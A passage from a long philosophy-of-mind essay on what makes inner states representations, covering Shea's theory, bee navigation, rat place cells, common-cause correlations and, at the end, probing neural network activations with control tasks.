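Shea answers that he was asking which outcomes count as successes, not what cognitive science as a whole explains. Some of Rupert's examples fit Shea's account. People with delusions, for instance, run into difficulties partly because they misrepresent the world. But when scientists study brain damage, or how seeing one thing can affect a person's response to the next, they may explain behaviour by the properties of the representations' vehicles rather than by their contents.

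He adds that success, in his sense, needn't be good. Catching a child who falls from a climbing frame and stabbing someone in the heart can both be successes. This clarification is reasonable, but his answer also concedes that much of cognitive science doesn't need content. His argument against explaining behaviour by vehicles alone therefore depends on cases in which an animal achieves or fails to achieve something in its surroundings.

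John Krakauer thinks the theory finds representations in systems too simple to have them. According to Shea, Krakauer holds that representation requires at least some kind of *decoupled* model, which the system can use without reacting directly to what is in front of it. One of his examples is a frog that can still wipe irritants off various parts of its body, and can use different limbs to do it, after an experimenter has destroyed its brain.

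Shea agrees that the frog's wiping seems robust, but this doesn't settle whether it involves representations. It involves none if the frog just has a separate reflex for each case, but it may involve some if the frog relies on inner states that correlate with something further out. Which is true is an empirical question, and we can't answer it just by watching the behaviour.

More generally, Shea accuses Krakauer of confusing how we can tell that a system has representations with what it takes to have them. Physicists need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not a cannonball's path, though what the theory describes is present in both. Similarly, Shea argues, simple systems can have representations even when nobody needs to mention them to explain the systems' behaviour.

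Shea's reply is a good answer to the claim that simple systems cannot have content, but it doesn't show that their content explains anything, so a sceptic who denies that it does could accept the whole reply. A physicist who uses general relativity for the cannonball gets a slightly more accurate answer, whereas on Shea's own account, a scientist who cites the contents of a very simple system may get no better explanation at all.

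### Does content have to cause anything?

If a state's content depends on its history and on things outside the animal, it is hard to see how that content could affect the animal's muscles. Shea therefore considers whether a property can explain an event without causing it. He draws on the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who discuss a square peg that won't go into a round hole of the same area. The peg's squareness explains why it doesn't fit, but they argue that physical contact between particular parts of the peg and the edge of the hole is what stops it.

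Jackson and Pettit call this a *program explanation*. We learn from it that some condition of a certain general kind was enough for the result, but not which particular condition produced it. A *process explanation* cites the properties that caused the result.

Explanations of a recruit's success fit this description. When one dance sends a recruit north and another sends a recruit south, the dances, flights and flowers are all different. Saying that both recruits found food because the dances were true leaves out these differences and mentions only what the cases share, which is that there was food at the place the dance represented. Truth doesn't have to push anything to be relevant to the recruits' success. The sceptic therefore can't dismiss content simply because a state's physical properties determine what it does next. (The argument that correlations and functions can explain the same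 success is unaffected.)

Shea leaves open whether content is also a cause. One difficulty is that content depends on history, and another is that a theory of content partly defines it by the effects it is supposed to explain. But he warns against assuming that all causation happens at a lower level. If the firing of neurons rules out content as a cause, then chemical and electrical processes may rule out the firing of neurons in the same way. One could repeat this argument down to fundamental physics, where there are arguably no causes at all.

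## Do internal maps explain more than states that merely correlate?

Most of the examples so far concern single states, such as one that correlates with nectar or with the number of objects in a bucket. Someone who uses a map also relies on the distances and directions between its points. Some philosophers conclude that the sceptic's objection does not apply to map-like states in the brain. If the relations between inner states guide an animal's behaviour, a list of what each state correlates with will omit part of the explanation. Even Ramsey, who compared feature-detecting cells to firing pins, made an exception for inner maps.

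### A shortcut

An invented animal has its nest 50 metres west of a fruit tree and 120 metres south of a pond. It has often walked from the nest to each place and back, but never between the tree and the pond. It might have learned four separate associations:

| Where it is | What it wants | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Nest | Fruit | Walks 50 m east |
| Nest | Water | Walks 120 m north |
| Tree | Its nest | Walks 50 m west |
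| Pond | Its nest | Walks 120 m south |

If it gets thirsty at the tree, no entry applies. The best it can do is go home first, which makes the journey 170 metres.

Now suppose the animal stores each place as a pair of numbers, for metres east and metres north of the nest. The nest is (0, 0), the tree (50, 0) and the pond (0, 120). Subtracting the tree's pair from the pond's gives (−50, 120), or 50 metres west and 120 metres north. The straight route from the tree to the pond is therefore 130 metres long, at a bearing of about 337°. The animal can take this route correctly on its first try.

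Adding an entry for the new route to the list would record the animal's success without explaining it. For ten places, the list would also need 90 entries, one for each journey from one place to another, while the second animal would need only ten pairs of numbers. The two animals would make different mistakes as well. If the stored pair for the pond changed to (0, 90), the second animal would stop 30 metres south of the pond whether it came from the nest or the tree, but an error in one entry of the list would affect only one journey.

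The four entries contain enough information to work out the shortcut, since 50 metres west plus 120 metres north is the right answer. But an animal that simply acts on whichever entry applies cannot use that information. It would have to combine the entries, and then they would no longer work as separate associations.

### Correspondence and use

A *structural correspondence* is a mapping that preserves relations. Shea defines it for a relation V between vehicles and a relation H between things in the world. There has to be a function f that assigns each vehicle to one of the things, such that for every pair of vehicles

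V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

This means V holds between two vehicles exactly when H holds between the things they correspond to. In the example, the vehicles are the states storing the three pairs of numbers, and f maps them to the nest, the tree and the pond. V could hold when subtracting the first state's pair from the second's gives (−50, 120). H would then hold when the second place is 50 metres west and 120 metres north of the first. V holds only from the tree's state to the pond's, and H holds only from the tree to the pond.

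Correspondences like this are extremely easy to find. However we assign any three pebbles to the three places, we can define a relation that holds between two pebbles exactly when H holds between their places. Shea remarks that the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London already corresponded to the towns, mountains and rivers of India before the Survey of India mapped them.

He therefore requires the system to use the correspondence. The system's processing must respond systematically to V, and H must matter to its task. Vervet monkeys' alarm calls fail the first condition. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards than snakes, so one can define a matching order for the three calls. But a monkey that hears the leopard call does not compare it with the other two, so the order does not affect its behaviour. A correspondence gives states their content only if it also directly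 explains how the system succeeds, rather than merely accompanying another correspondence that does.

The psychologist Randy Gallistel proposed something similar in 1990. On his view, a brain represents part of the world if operations on its states solve problems about the things those states correspond to. The operations therefore have to make sense for those things. Subtracting one position from another gives the route between them, but subtracting footballers' shirt numbers gives nothing useful. One can only sensibly check whether two shirt numbers are the same. Artiga explains in *Understanding Structural Representations* that Gallistel calls such cases impoverished and contrasts them with rich ones like path integration, in which the brain performs several operations.

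Shea thinks Gallistel is too generous in accepting correspondences that exist only because of how a later process interprets the symbols. A look-up table could then qualify, even if no relation between its symbols affected the processing. The first animal's four associations amount to such a table.

### Place cells

The standard example of an inner map is the network of *place cells*, the cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire at particular places. Together they correlate very closely with the rat's position, but Shea points out that this correlation alone does not make them a map. A rat could learn to pull a lever whenever a certain cell fires, and this would use only that cell's correlation with a place. The network is map-like because cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. The cells' physical layout does not mirror the ground, since neighbouring cells need not correspond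 to neighbouring places.

When the rat rests or sleeps, its place cells fire in sequences that no longer depend on where it is. In *replay*, the sequence follows a route the rat has taken before. In *preplay*, it follows a route the rat is about to take, often to a place where it has found food or only seen it.

Shea supposes for simplicity that the rat runs through several sequences of cells and follows the shortest. If one sequence has six cells and another has nine, the first probably corresponds to the shorter route. In most models, the search instead spreads across all the cells at once. Either way, the rat would be using co-activation as a stand-in for distance, so on Shea's theory the co-activation of two cells represents that two places are close together.

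Replay makes it hard to explain the cells' role by what each one correlates with. Suppose a cell fires 100 times, 60 of them when the rat is at the far end of a track and 40 when it is resting elsewhere. The 40 firings weaken the cell's correlation with the far end, just as the two occasions without nectar weakened R's correlation with nectar, but nobody thinks the resting rat has mistaken its position 40 times. A critic can correctly reply that the correlation is still strong while the rat is moving, and that resting sequences correlate with routes. But a route involves many cells in a certain order, so this reply depends on relations between the cells.

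These relations might just be more correlations. Shea agrees that they usually carry information, because the rat learns them by exploring, but he argues that a correspondence can be useful without carrying information. If a new place cell with no connection to the senses joined the network, its links to other cells would be enough to make it represent a place. Or an animal's brain might happen to have a cycle of ten stages that matches the ten main stages of a plant's life. The animal could use the intervals in the cycle to work out those in the plant's life, even though the match was an accident.

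The evidence that rats use their place cells like this is suggestive but not conclusive. Dopkins (2023) shows in *Philosophical Dimensions of the Morris Water Maze* that behaviour alone cannot settle the question. The maze is a round tub of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface, and after about eight trials a rat swims straight to the platform from varied starting points. It might be consulting a map, but researchers have also suggested that it follows its own scent trail, or has learned which way to swim when a landmark appears in a certain part of its view. With enough of these landmark associations, the rat could swim the same routes without a map. The recordings of replay and preplay make a map more plausible, though *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that nobody has yet observed a map-like representation in neural activity at any scale.

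### The argument from detectors

Some critics deny that maps and detectors differ. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that anything that meets the conditions for a structural representation also meets those for a detector, and vice versa. In his view, philosophers see a difference only because they are thinking of the mental models people use in memory and imagination. Structural representations as usually defined exist even in plants. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, hold that the difference is one of degree, and Facchin also argues that detectors qualify as structural representations. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, thinks that structural representations are just analog ones, which include the column of liquid in a thermometer.

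Artiga illustrates the argument with a cricket that escapes from bats by hearing their ultrasound. In a simplified version, one cell in the cricket's auditory organ is either on or off. Suppose the cell fires 50 times faster when it is on, and ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of the usual background noise. The relation "fires 50 times faster than" between the cell's states then corresponds to the relation "has 20,000 times the frequency of" between the sounds, and the cricket escapes because each state occurs with the right sound. If a structural representation is just a set of states that helps an animal because it corresponds to something, the cricket has one. But the cell is also a detector, so if Ramsey is right that detectors are mere relays, calling something a map will not show that it is more than a relay.

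But an experiment could test whether the cricket uses the relation between the two states. An experimenter could inject a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times faster when it is on, while "on" still goes with ultrasound and "off" with its absence. The cricket would escape as often as before, so its success does not depend on the ratio of 50 to 1. Artiga, who describes this test, concludes that the argument works only against a loose definition.

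The same test should give a different result for the rat. Suppose an experimenter could scramble which place cells activate which, while each cell still fired at its usual place. The rat should still be able to respond correctly to where it is, but it should plan bad routes. This is the clearest difference between a map and a set of detectors, and it is a difference in kind.

### Artiga's criticism

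Artiga nevertheless doubts that the use of a correspondence is what makes maps such good examples of representation. He considers a series of definitions, each of which keeps the requirements of the one before and adds another:

| What the definition adds | An example that meets it |
|---|---|
| Single states help because of a correspondence | The cricket's cell |
| The relations between states help too | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
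| Some component responds to the relation | Cells that fire in step for features of one object |
| The system performs various mathematical operations | Comparing a remembered view with the present one |
| The system can use the states offline | The rat's place cells |

The bee's link helps it because yellow flowers tend to provide nectar. If a child painted all the flowers in a garden pink, bees there would learn a link that failed as soon as the paint came off. Still, such a link may consist of only two connected detectors, so the second definition is also too loose for anyone who wants to distinguish maps from detectors.

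The stricter definitions exclude detectors, but Artiga argues that the features they add then seem to matter most. The cricket's cell and the rat's map both depend on a correspondence, yet only the map is a clear case of representation. The difference is probably due to something the cricket lacks, such as the ability to plan a route to a place that is out of sight. Artiga also doubts that the added features belong together. A circadian clock, for instance, is a simple detector of the time of day, but it can run correctly for days without any sign of daylight.

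This is a serious problem for the claim that using a correspondence is what makes something a representation, but less of a problem for the claim that maps explain more than separate correlations do. A rat that replayed its place cells in random order would also be using them offline, but it wouldn't find a shorter route. The replay helps only if the order in which the cells fire matches the order of the places, so offline use and correspondence together explain the rat's success.

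### Replies from defenders

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that similarity between a map and the ground can cause success. They rely on an account of causation by the philosopher James Woodward, on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Changing how closely the rat's map resembles its surroundings should change how well it finds its way. (They add that this holds only up to a point, since a map with too much detail is costly to make and use.)

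The animal with the stored numbers shows why similarity matters here, and not just the state of its brain. It sets out from the nest to drink:

| Stored distance to the pond | Pond 120 m north | Pond 90 m north |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | It arrives | It goes 30 m too far |
| 90 m | It stops 30 m short | It arrives |

Success depends on whether the stored number matches the pond's position, so neither alone is enough to predict it. But one could draw up the same kind of table for the cricket's cell and the presence of a bat, so the argument applies to detectors as well as maps. To distinguish the two, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that a detector merely reacts to what is in front of it, whereas a system with a map partly controls how it uses the map.

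In *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, Lee and Calder (2023) set four conditions that they treat as enough for a state to represent, though not as the only way to represent. The state must correspond to something relevant to the task, it must guide action through that correspondence, the system must be able to use it offline, and the system must be able to detect when it fails to match. They defend the list by comparing inner maps to ordinary ones, much as biologists call the heart a pump because it works like one.

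That does not answer Artiga's worry that the features can occur separately, but the condition about error is a useful addition. If the animal arrives at (0, 90), finds dry ground and corrects its stored pair, the mismatch has made a difference to the animal itself, not only to an observer assessing it. A sceptic would call this a comparison between expected and actual input. Egan could likewise explain the shortcut by adding structural correspondences to the correlations in her ecological component. So separate correlations alone cannot explain what an animal does with an inner map, but a critic who also cites relations need not appeal to content.

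### Do bees use a map?

The dance follows a mapping rule, but it is not a map in Shea's sense. Dances are an organised set of signs, and a recruit can use each one on its own. It does not compare dances to work out where to fly, so the relations between them play no part in its processing.

Even if biologists decide that bees have no map, it would not follow that their inner states merely correlate with things. The alternative explanations, path integration and steering by remembered views, also involve more than detectors. Path integration is one of Gallistel's rich cases. When a bee steers by remembered views, the difference between the stored view and the present one corresponds to the bee's distance from the goal. Artiga thinks this meets every requirement in his series except offline use.

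An experiment that favours a map over path integration and remembered views has to make both of the alternatives unhelpful. Suppose someone carries the invented animal from its nest to the tree in a closed box. It has not walked, so its path integration still places it at the nest. If it relies on path integration, it will walk 120 metres north and end up 50 metres east of the pond. Remembered views will not help if nothing it can see from the tree resembles what it has seen at the pond or on the way there. If it still sets off straight for the pond, it must have recognised the tree and worked out where the pond lies from there.

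The equivalent for bees would be to fly straight to a feeder after an experimenter has carried them to a familiar place. The feeder should lie in a different direction from both the hive and the virtual feeder, and bees that don't know the area should fail. Ideally, the bees would never have visited the feeder, so they couldn't remember the view from it.

Existing experiments haven't quite produced this result. The displaced foragers had visited the feeder before, and the clock-shift experiments didn't rule out that bees were guided by views. The experiments with displaced recruits come closest because those bees knew of the feeder only from a dance, but the results were strongest where the hive lay in roughly the same direction as the feeder. The evidence makes a map more likely but doesn't exclude the alternatives.

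Even a clear result might not show whether the animal uses a full map or a vector map. If the animal in the box had stored the vector from the tree to the nest, it could add this to the vector from the nest to the pond and find the same shortcut without placing everything in one set of coordinates. The difference matters to biologists, but the argument against separate correlations works in either case, because both methods combine stored states according to how the places are related.

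## When one cause produces several correlations, which condition is represented?

Whether a bee relies on a map or on simpler methods, each of its inner states correlates with many conditions. Some of these correlations exist only because of a *common cause*, a condition that produces two others that don't affect each other. For example, rain wets the streets and makes people open umbrellas, so open umbrellas are a good sign of wet streets, but closing the umbrellas would not dry the streets. Likewise, a scientist who ascribes content because of a correlation may pick a condition that shares a cause with the animal's state but neither causes that state nor results from it.

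### Warm afternoons

Suppose a bee's sun compass has only two settings, one for the morning sun and one for the afternoon sun. The bee flies equally often in the morning and the afternoon, and its setting matches the time of day with probability 0.9. The air is warm with probability 0.8 in the afternoon and 0.2 in the morning. The temperature does not affect the setting, and the setting does not affect the temperature. In 200 flights, one would expect these numbers:

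| Time of day | Bee's setting | Warm | Cool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | Afternoon | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Afternoon | Morning | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Morning | Afternoon | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Morning | Morning | 18 | 72 | 90 |

The air is warm on 100 of the 200 flights overall, and on 74 of the 100 flights when the bee has the afternoon setting. The setting raises the probability of warmth from 0.5 to 0.74, so it carries correlational information about warmth.

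*Conditioning* on the time of day means looking at the mornings and the afternoons separately. In the afternoon, the air is warm on 72 of the 90 flights with the afternoon setting and on 8 of the 10 with the morning setting, which is 80 per cent in both cases. In the morning, the air is warm on 20 per cent of the flights with each setting. Someone who already knows the time of day therefore learns nothing more about the temperature from the bee's setting.

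The time of day *screens off* the correlation. As Papineau defines it, a condition C screens off the correlation between X and Y if

P(X & Y) ≠ P(X) × P(Y)

but

P(X & Y | C) = P(X | C) × P(Y | C)

Overall, the afternoon setting and warmth occur together with probability 0.37, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. In the afternoon, they occur together with probability 0.72, which is the product of their separate afternoon probabilities, 0.9 and 0.8.

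Real data are rarely this tidy. If late afternoons were warmer than early ones, and the bee's setting were also more reliable late in the afternoon, temperature and reliability would still be correlated within the afternoon flights. Removing that correlation would require dividing the day more finely.

An experimenter could run a more direct test by heating the air on flights chosen at random. The bee would have the afternoon setting on half of those flights, not on 74 per cent, because heating the air doesn't make it afternoon.

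Warmth also doesn't affect whether the bee reaches its destination. A bee with the afternoon setting flies the right way if the sun is in its afternoon position, but it would get lost on a warm morning.

### The same numbers for a storm

A state may represent a condition that correlates with it only through a common cause. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) gives the example of someone who looks at a barometer and then takes an umbrella. A drop in air pressure moves the needle and brings the storm, but the storm does not move the needle.

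Suppose we replace the afternoon in the table with low pressure, the afternoon setting with a low reading, and warmth with a storm. In a place with enough bad weather, every number could stay the same. A low reading would raise the probability of a storm from 0.5 to 0.74, but someone who already knew the pressure would learn nothing more about the storm from it. Yet the storm is what matters to the person with the umbrella, because low pressure alone would not make them wet.

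Conditioning therefore cannot show whether a correlate matters. The warmth and the storm have the same statistics, and neither influences the state that correlates with them, but only the storm affects whether the response was worthwhile. To find that out, we have to look at what happens after the response. For example, an umbrella is useless on a day when the pressure falls but no rain follows.

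(The barometer's own reading is not wrong on such a day, because its makers designed it to measure pressure. The mistake is the person's expectation of a storm.)

### Healthy bees

A common cause can also make correct representation appear to explain success. Suppose healthy and sick bees fly home to a hive in plain view, so none of them needs its compass. Illness weakens the sick bees' wings and disturbs their clocks, which makes their compass settings less reliable.

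| | Got home with a correct setting | Got home with a wrong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy bees | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Sick bees | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
| All bees | 56 of 120 | 24 of 80 |

Overall, 47 per cent of the bees with a correct setting get home, compared with 30 per cent of the others. But the setting itself makes no difference, since 60 per cent of healthy bees and 20 per cent of sick bees get home whether their setting is correct or not.

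Defining content by success would not remove this problem. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends theories that do this, including Millikan's, against Godfrey-Smith's worry that such content is too closely tied to success to explain it. Even if the defence works, a definition only specifies when a bee's setting counts as correct, not whether being correct helped these 200 bees.

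We need to change the setting, or the world it should match, without affecting the bees' health. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, holds that psychology explains behaviour by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed the relevant factors, including psychological states. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski apply a similar standard to inner maps. By this standard, the bees' settings do not explain which bees got home, because changing a setting would not have affected whether a bee returned.

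### Does the condition have to be a cause?

The philosopher Karen Neander proposed a way to exclude conditions like warmth. On her theory, as Collier describes it, a perceptual state represents C only if the animal's sensory system has the function of producing that state in response to C. Heating the air does not change the bee's setting, so the setting cannot represent warmth.

Neander's main example is the toad. When a worm crawls past, T5.2 cells in the toad's midbrain fire and the toad tries to catch the worm. The cells respond best to a rectangle moving along its longer axis, or to a moving square no wider than 43 per cent of the toad's snout. They also respond to a distasteful red earthworm, *Eisenia foetida*, which is not toad prey. Neander concludes that being prey does not make the cells fire, so they represent only that something has a wormlike shape and movement, which she calls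 being "wormy". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her theory gives a content like "small dark moving thing" for the similar case of the frog.

Neander wants content to explain how vision works, and her answer suits that aim. One group of cells excites T5.2 cells and another inhibits them, and the balance between excitation and inhibition makes T5.2 cells sensitive to certain shapes and movements. Knowing which animals toads can eat would not help us understand this circuit.

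But the theory excludes prey for the same reason that it excludes warmth, although toads need prey and bees do not need warm air to steer. Collier objects that the theory therefore cannot fully explain why the toad snaps. Snapping is appropriate only when there is something to eat, and a worm's shape does not feed the toad. Neander could reply that her theory covers only perception, not beliefs such as a person's belief that a storm is coming. That would deal with the barometer example, but the toad's case involves perception, so Collier's objection would still apply.

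Collier replaces causation with covariation, so that a perceptual state represents C if it has the function of covarying with C, even if C never causes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske had already allowed that a state can indicate a condition because the two have a common cause, provided that they don't occur together merely by coincidence.

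If covariation were enough for representation, the bees' settings would also represent warmth, so Collier relies on the distinction between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it. Thumping hearts were selected, but only for their pumping. Similarly, bees' ancestors may have had settings that covaried with warmth, but they would have found their way just as well if afternoons had been cold. They were lucky to have settings that covaried with the sun's position, and selection favoured this covariation.

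Collier thinks that selection favoured toad cells for covarying with both worm-shaped things and prey. If all prey were brown, toads that responded to brown things would catch as much prey as toads that responded to worm-shaped things, but one kind of circuit might take fewer resources to build and run. Tracking prey and tracking worm-shaped things therefore make separate contributions to the toad's survival. Collier gives the cells both contents, "wormy" to explain how the circuit works and "prey" to explain what it is for.

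This solves the problem of the storm, but it is less clear which other conditions should count as contents. Worm-shaped things cast certain patterns of light on the toad's eye, and the cells covary with those patterns too. Collier treats the patterns as *channel conditions*, like the wires between a fuel tank and its gauge, partly because no biologist would find them useful in a model of how the circuit evolved. The choice of content then depends on what biologists find useful, which is close to what Egan has argued.

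*How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (Heemskerk, 2024) instead proposes that a state represents the item in the environment with which it shares the most mutual information, after its function has narrowed the candidates to those that could explain the capacity under study. In the bee example, the setting shares about 0.53 bits with the time of day and only 0.17 with warmth, so it represents the time of day. But the barometer example has the same numbers, so the most informative candidate there is the pressure, not the storm. The storm is the content only if the function has already excluded pressure, in which case the function determines the content rather than the amount of information.

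### Shea's test

Shea asks which condition caused the behaviour to persist. In Shea's example, a rat in a maze sets off from a place L and finds food, and the reward makes it more likely to do the same again. While it was at L, one of its place cells was firing. Suppose that this cell's firing correlates with three conditions:

- the rat is at L;
- the rat is somewhere with a little black dot on the floor;
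- the rat is somewhere with certain visible features at certain angles to one another.

Setting off in that direction led to food because the rat was at L. An explanation that mentions the black dot instead must add that the dot makes it likely that the rat is at L. The explanation that mentions L needs no such addition, so Shea calls it *unmediated* and concludes that the cell represents L.

Shea's test concerns what made the resulting behaviour succeed, not what makes the cell fire. The visible features may well make it fire, and Neander's theory would then favour them. This difference explains why Shea's theory can exclude warmth but allow the storm. To explain a bee's safe return by the warm air, we would have to add that warm air usually means afternoon, whereas we can cite the storm directly to explain why taking the umbrella helped.

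The frog gets fed because its tongue goes to a spot where there is a fly. The fly's black color does not help feed the frog, even if nearly all the little black things around it are flies. Shea compares this to weighing. Larger objects tend to be heavier, but an object's mass tips the scales, not its volume.

He doesn't claim this fully settles the case of real frogs. The cause of the frog's survival may be a fly, as biologists classify it, or a nutritious flying object. Real frogs may also use the same early visual signal for several purposes, which would favour a content more like "little black thing".

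Shea also has to account for states that are only steps towards an action. In one of his cases, a state that correlates with colour and another that correlates with local motion combine to produce a third, which correlates with the direction in which an object is moving. The animal gets its reward because of the object's direction, not its colour. But colour helps explain how the third state comes to correlate with direction, so the first state can represent colour. Similarly, an early state in the bee's odometer might represent image motion, even though a later one represents the distance to the food.

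Shea's view doesn't require any causal connection between a state and what it represents. He imagines a frog whose cells respond to patches of light on the ground, where prey tends to land shortly afterwards. The prey arrives too late to have caused the firing, but he would still say that the cells represent prey. Paul Pietroski imagines another case, in which creatures called kimus like the colour red. The red sun attracts them up the hills at dusk, away from the snorfs, predators that hunt only in the valleys. Pietroski finds it obvious that a kimu represents redness. Shea gives such intuitions little weight, and says that a simple enough kimu would represent the snorf-free direction.

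As a practical check, Shea also suggests asking which correlation would most improve the animal's performance if it were stronger, and most harm it if it were weaker, with everything else kept the same. If the bee's setting matched the time of day on every flight instead of 90 per cent of them, the bee would get lost less often. But if someone used heaters to make the air warm whenever the bee had the afternoon setting, the bee would get lost just as often as before. The check can fail because a backup system might hide the effect of weakening a correlation that matters.

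| | Warmth for the bee | Prey for the toad | Whether correctness helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | Excluded, because it does not cause the setting | Excluded | Left open |
| Collier | Excluded, because selection did not favour tracking it | Included, along with "wormy" | Left open |
| Shea | Excluded, because it explains success only indirectly | Included | Left open |

All three leave the last column open because they only specify what a state represents, given the facts about causes, selection or learning. Researchers still have to find out whether being correct made a difference to success or whether some other condition produced both, as with the sick bees.

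### What experiments can separate

The cleanest way to test whether recruits' success depends on the food's location is to move the food after the forager has left it, because the dance, the recruit's flight and the recruit's health stay the same. If recruits then find food less often, the cause must be the food's location. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a recruit can come across nectar by accident on its way, so the surrounding area should contain no other flowers.

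Shifting a bee's clock changes its compass setting without changing the sun or the weather. The bee then flies off course in a predictable way, which shows that it steers by the setting and needs the setting to match the sun. Heating the air would show that warmth has no such effect. But the anaesthetic used in the clock-shift experiments may also affect memory, so these experiments don't rule out a common cause as neatly as moving the food does.

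Researchers can also separate an animal's record of its journey from the place it is trying to reach. *Learning Organs* (Gallistel, 2000) describes an experiment in which researchers caught an ant as it was about to go home and released it on unfamiliar ground. The ant ran in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from where it was caught, then started to search. An ant's inner state normally correlates with both the journey it has made and the position of its nest. After the researchers moved this ant, its inner state correlated only with the journey, and it ran accordingly, although its success still depended on where the nest was.

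The patterned tunnel similarly separates image motion from distance for bees, and the length of the dance there follows image motion. But Neander and Shea would agree about every measurement, so the result doesn't decide between their theories. Neander could say that the bee's odometer represents image motion, because that is what it responds to. Shea could say that the dance represents the food's location, because that is what makes following the dance worthwhile.

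No feasible experiment seems able to separate some of the other candidates:

- **Distance or image motion along the route.** The dance might mean that food is 300 metres away, or that it is where a flight in that direction produces a certain amount of image motion. Suppose someone puts patterned screens along the route after the dance, so that a recruit stops too soon. On the first reading the dance was true and the recruit misjudged the distance. On the second the dance was false. Both readings predict the same flight.
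- **Worm-shaped things or worm-shaped things on Earth.** Collier argues that toads would have evolved the same cells if their ancestors had lived in an identical habitat on Mars. This is plausible, but nobody can run the test.
- **Prey that is nutritious, small or not poisonous.** Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, discusses dragonflies, which have cells that respond to small moving targets and catch their prey 95 per cent of the time. Suppose they eat only mosquitoes. A mosquito's being nutritious, small enough to catch and free of poison all helped dragonflies to survive. An experimenter could vary these properties one at a time, but would probably find that success depends on all of them.

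The dragonfly is the most serious of these cases for Shea, because the competing properties all cause success rather than merely correlate with it. His test rules out the light on the dragonfly's eye as what is represented, but it doesn't determine which of the mosquito's success-causing properties is. One could accept every candidate and say that the cells represent a small, nutritious, harmless mosquito. Artiga objects that such contents are far from those that scientists or anyone else would ascribe to the cells.

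It is also hard to test what evolution favoured, because experiments on living animals vary only present conditions. It is easier to establish which condition shaped a learned behaviour. For example, an experimenter who rewards a monkey for choosing the bucket with more objects, whatever their size, knows that the reward depended on number.

### Do causes settle the content?

Egan argues that even objective causal facts leave too many relations to choose from, and that preferring unmediated explanations to mediated ones reflects what theorists find helpful. Shea replies that the causes determine the content, and that the clarity of an explanation is only a consequence. Similarly, longer texts tend to be harder to explain, but a text's length depends on its word count, not on that difficulty.

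Shea is right about the black dot and the frog's fly, because whether blackness helped to feed a frog is a matter of fact, whatever anyone wants to explain. But Neander also relies on causal facts. Hers are about what makes a cell fire, while Shea's are about what made the response benefit the animal. Biologists could agree on all these facts and still disagree about which of them fix the content. Collier accepts two contents for the toad's cells because each serves a different explanatory purpose, which illustrates Egan's view very well.

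Explaining success does require more than correlation, because we have to choose among correlates. The bee's warm afternoons and the barometer's storms have identical statistics, so we can't use the table to determine which of them matters. We also need to know about causes, such as what steers the bee and what gets it home. But a sceptic can supply that information too. The bee got lost because its compass was set for the afternoon while the sun was still in the east. This explanation picks out the sun rather than the warmth without saying that the setting represents either.

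## How can one tell what a state inside a trained neural network represents?

Researchers can record every internal state of a trained neural network and change any of them, which nobody can do with a bee. The network passes its input through a series of *layers*, each of which produces a list of numbers called an *activation vector*. A language model, for example, takes in text as *tokens* (words or parts of words), computes a vector for each token at each layer, and uses the last layer's vector to predict the next token. If anything in the network is a vehicle, these vectors are. But the vectors are unlabeled, and each correlates with many properties of the text and the world.

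### What a probe measures

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read one property off a network's activation vectors. Suppose they want to know whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns from other words. They run sentences through the model, save each word's vector at one layer, and label it "noun" or "not a noun". Then they adjust the probe until its outputs match the labels, and test it on new sentences. They don't change the language model. A *linear* probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 3 and 1, it turns the vector (2, −1) into a score of 5, and a high score means "noun".

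As Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains, a probe's success sets a minimum for the mutual information between the vectors and the property. If half of all words are nouns, the uncertainty about each word is 1 bit. If the probe's average loss on new sentences is 0.3 bits, the vector removes at least 0.7 bits of that uncertainty. (A better probe might show that it removes more.)

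A successful probe therefore shows that the vectors carry correlational information, just as the invented insect's state R carried information about nectar. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if representation is a matter of carrying information, then nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. But this view of representation again raises the problem of error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about neural network research, imagines an image network with a vector for horses that also occurs when the network mistakes a cow at night for a horse. Researchers who look for a vector that occurs only with horses will overlook this one, or conclude that it means "horse or cow at night".

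A reader commenting on the dialogue suggests looking at the predictions that follow. Someone who sees the animal in the dark and confidently expects a horse has made a mistake if the light shows a cow, but someone who expects either brown fur or black and white spots has not. A probe can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the vector, not what the network does next.

### Random labels

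A probe may also succeed mainly because of its own computation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. A powerful enough probe could then compute the property from the vectors, even if the network had done none of that computation.

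Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the vectors of an early language model called ELMo, using 45 tags such as singular noun. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 tags at random. If "dog" got tag 17, it kept that tag wherever it occurred. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

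| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

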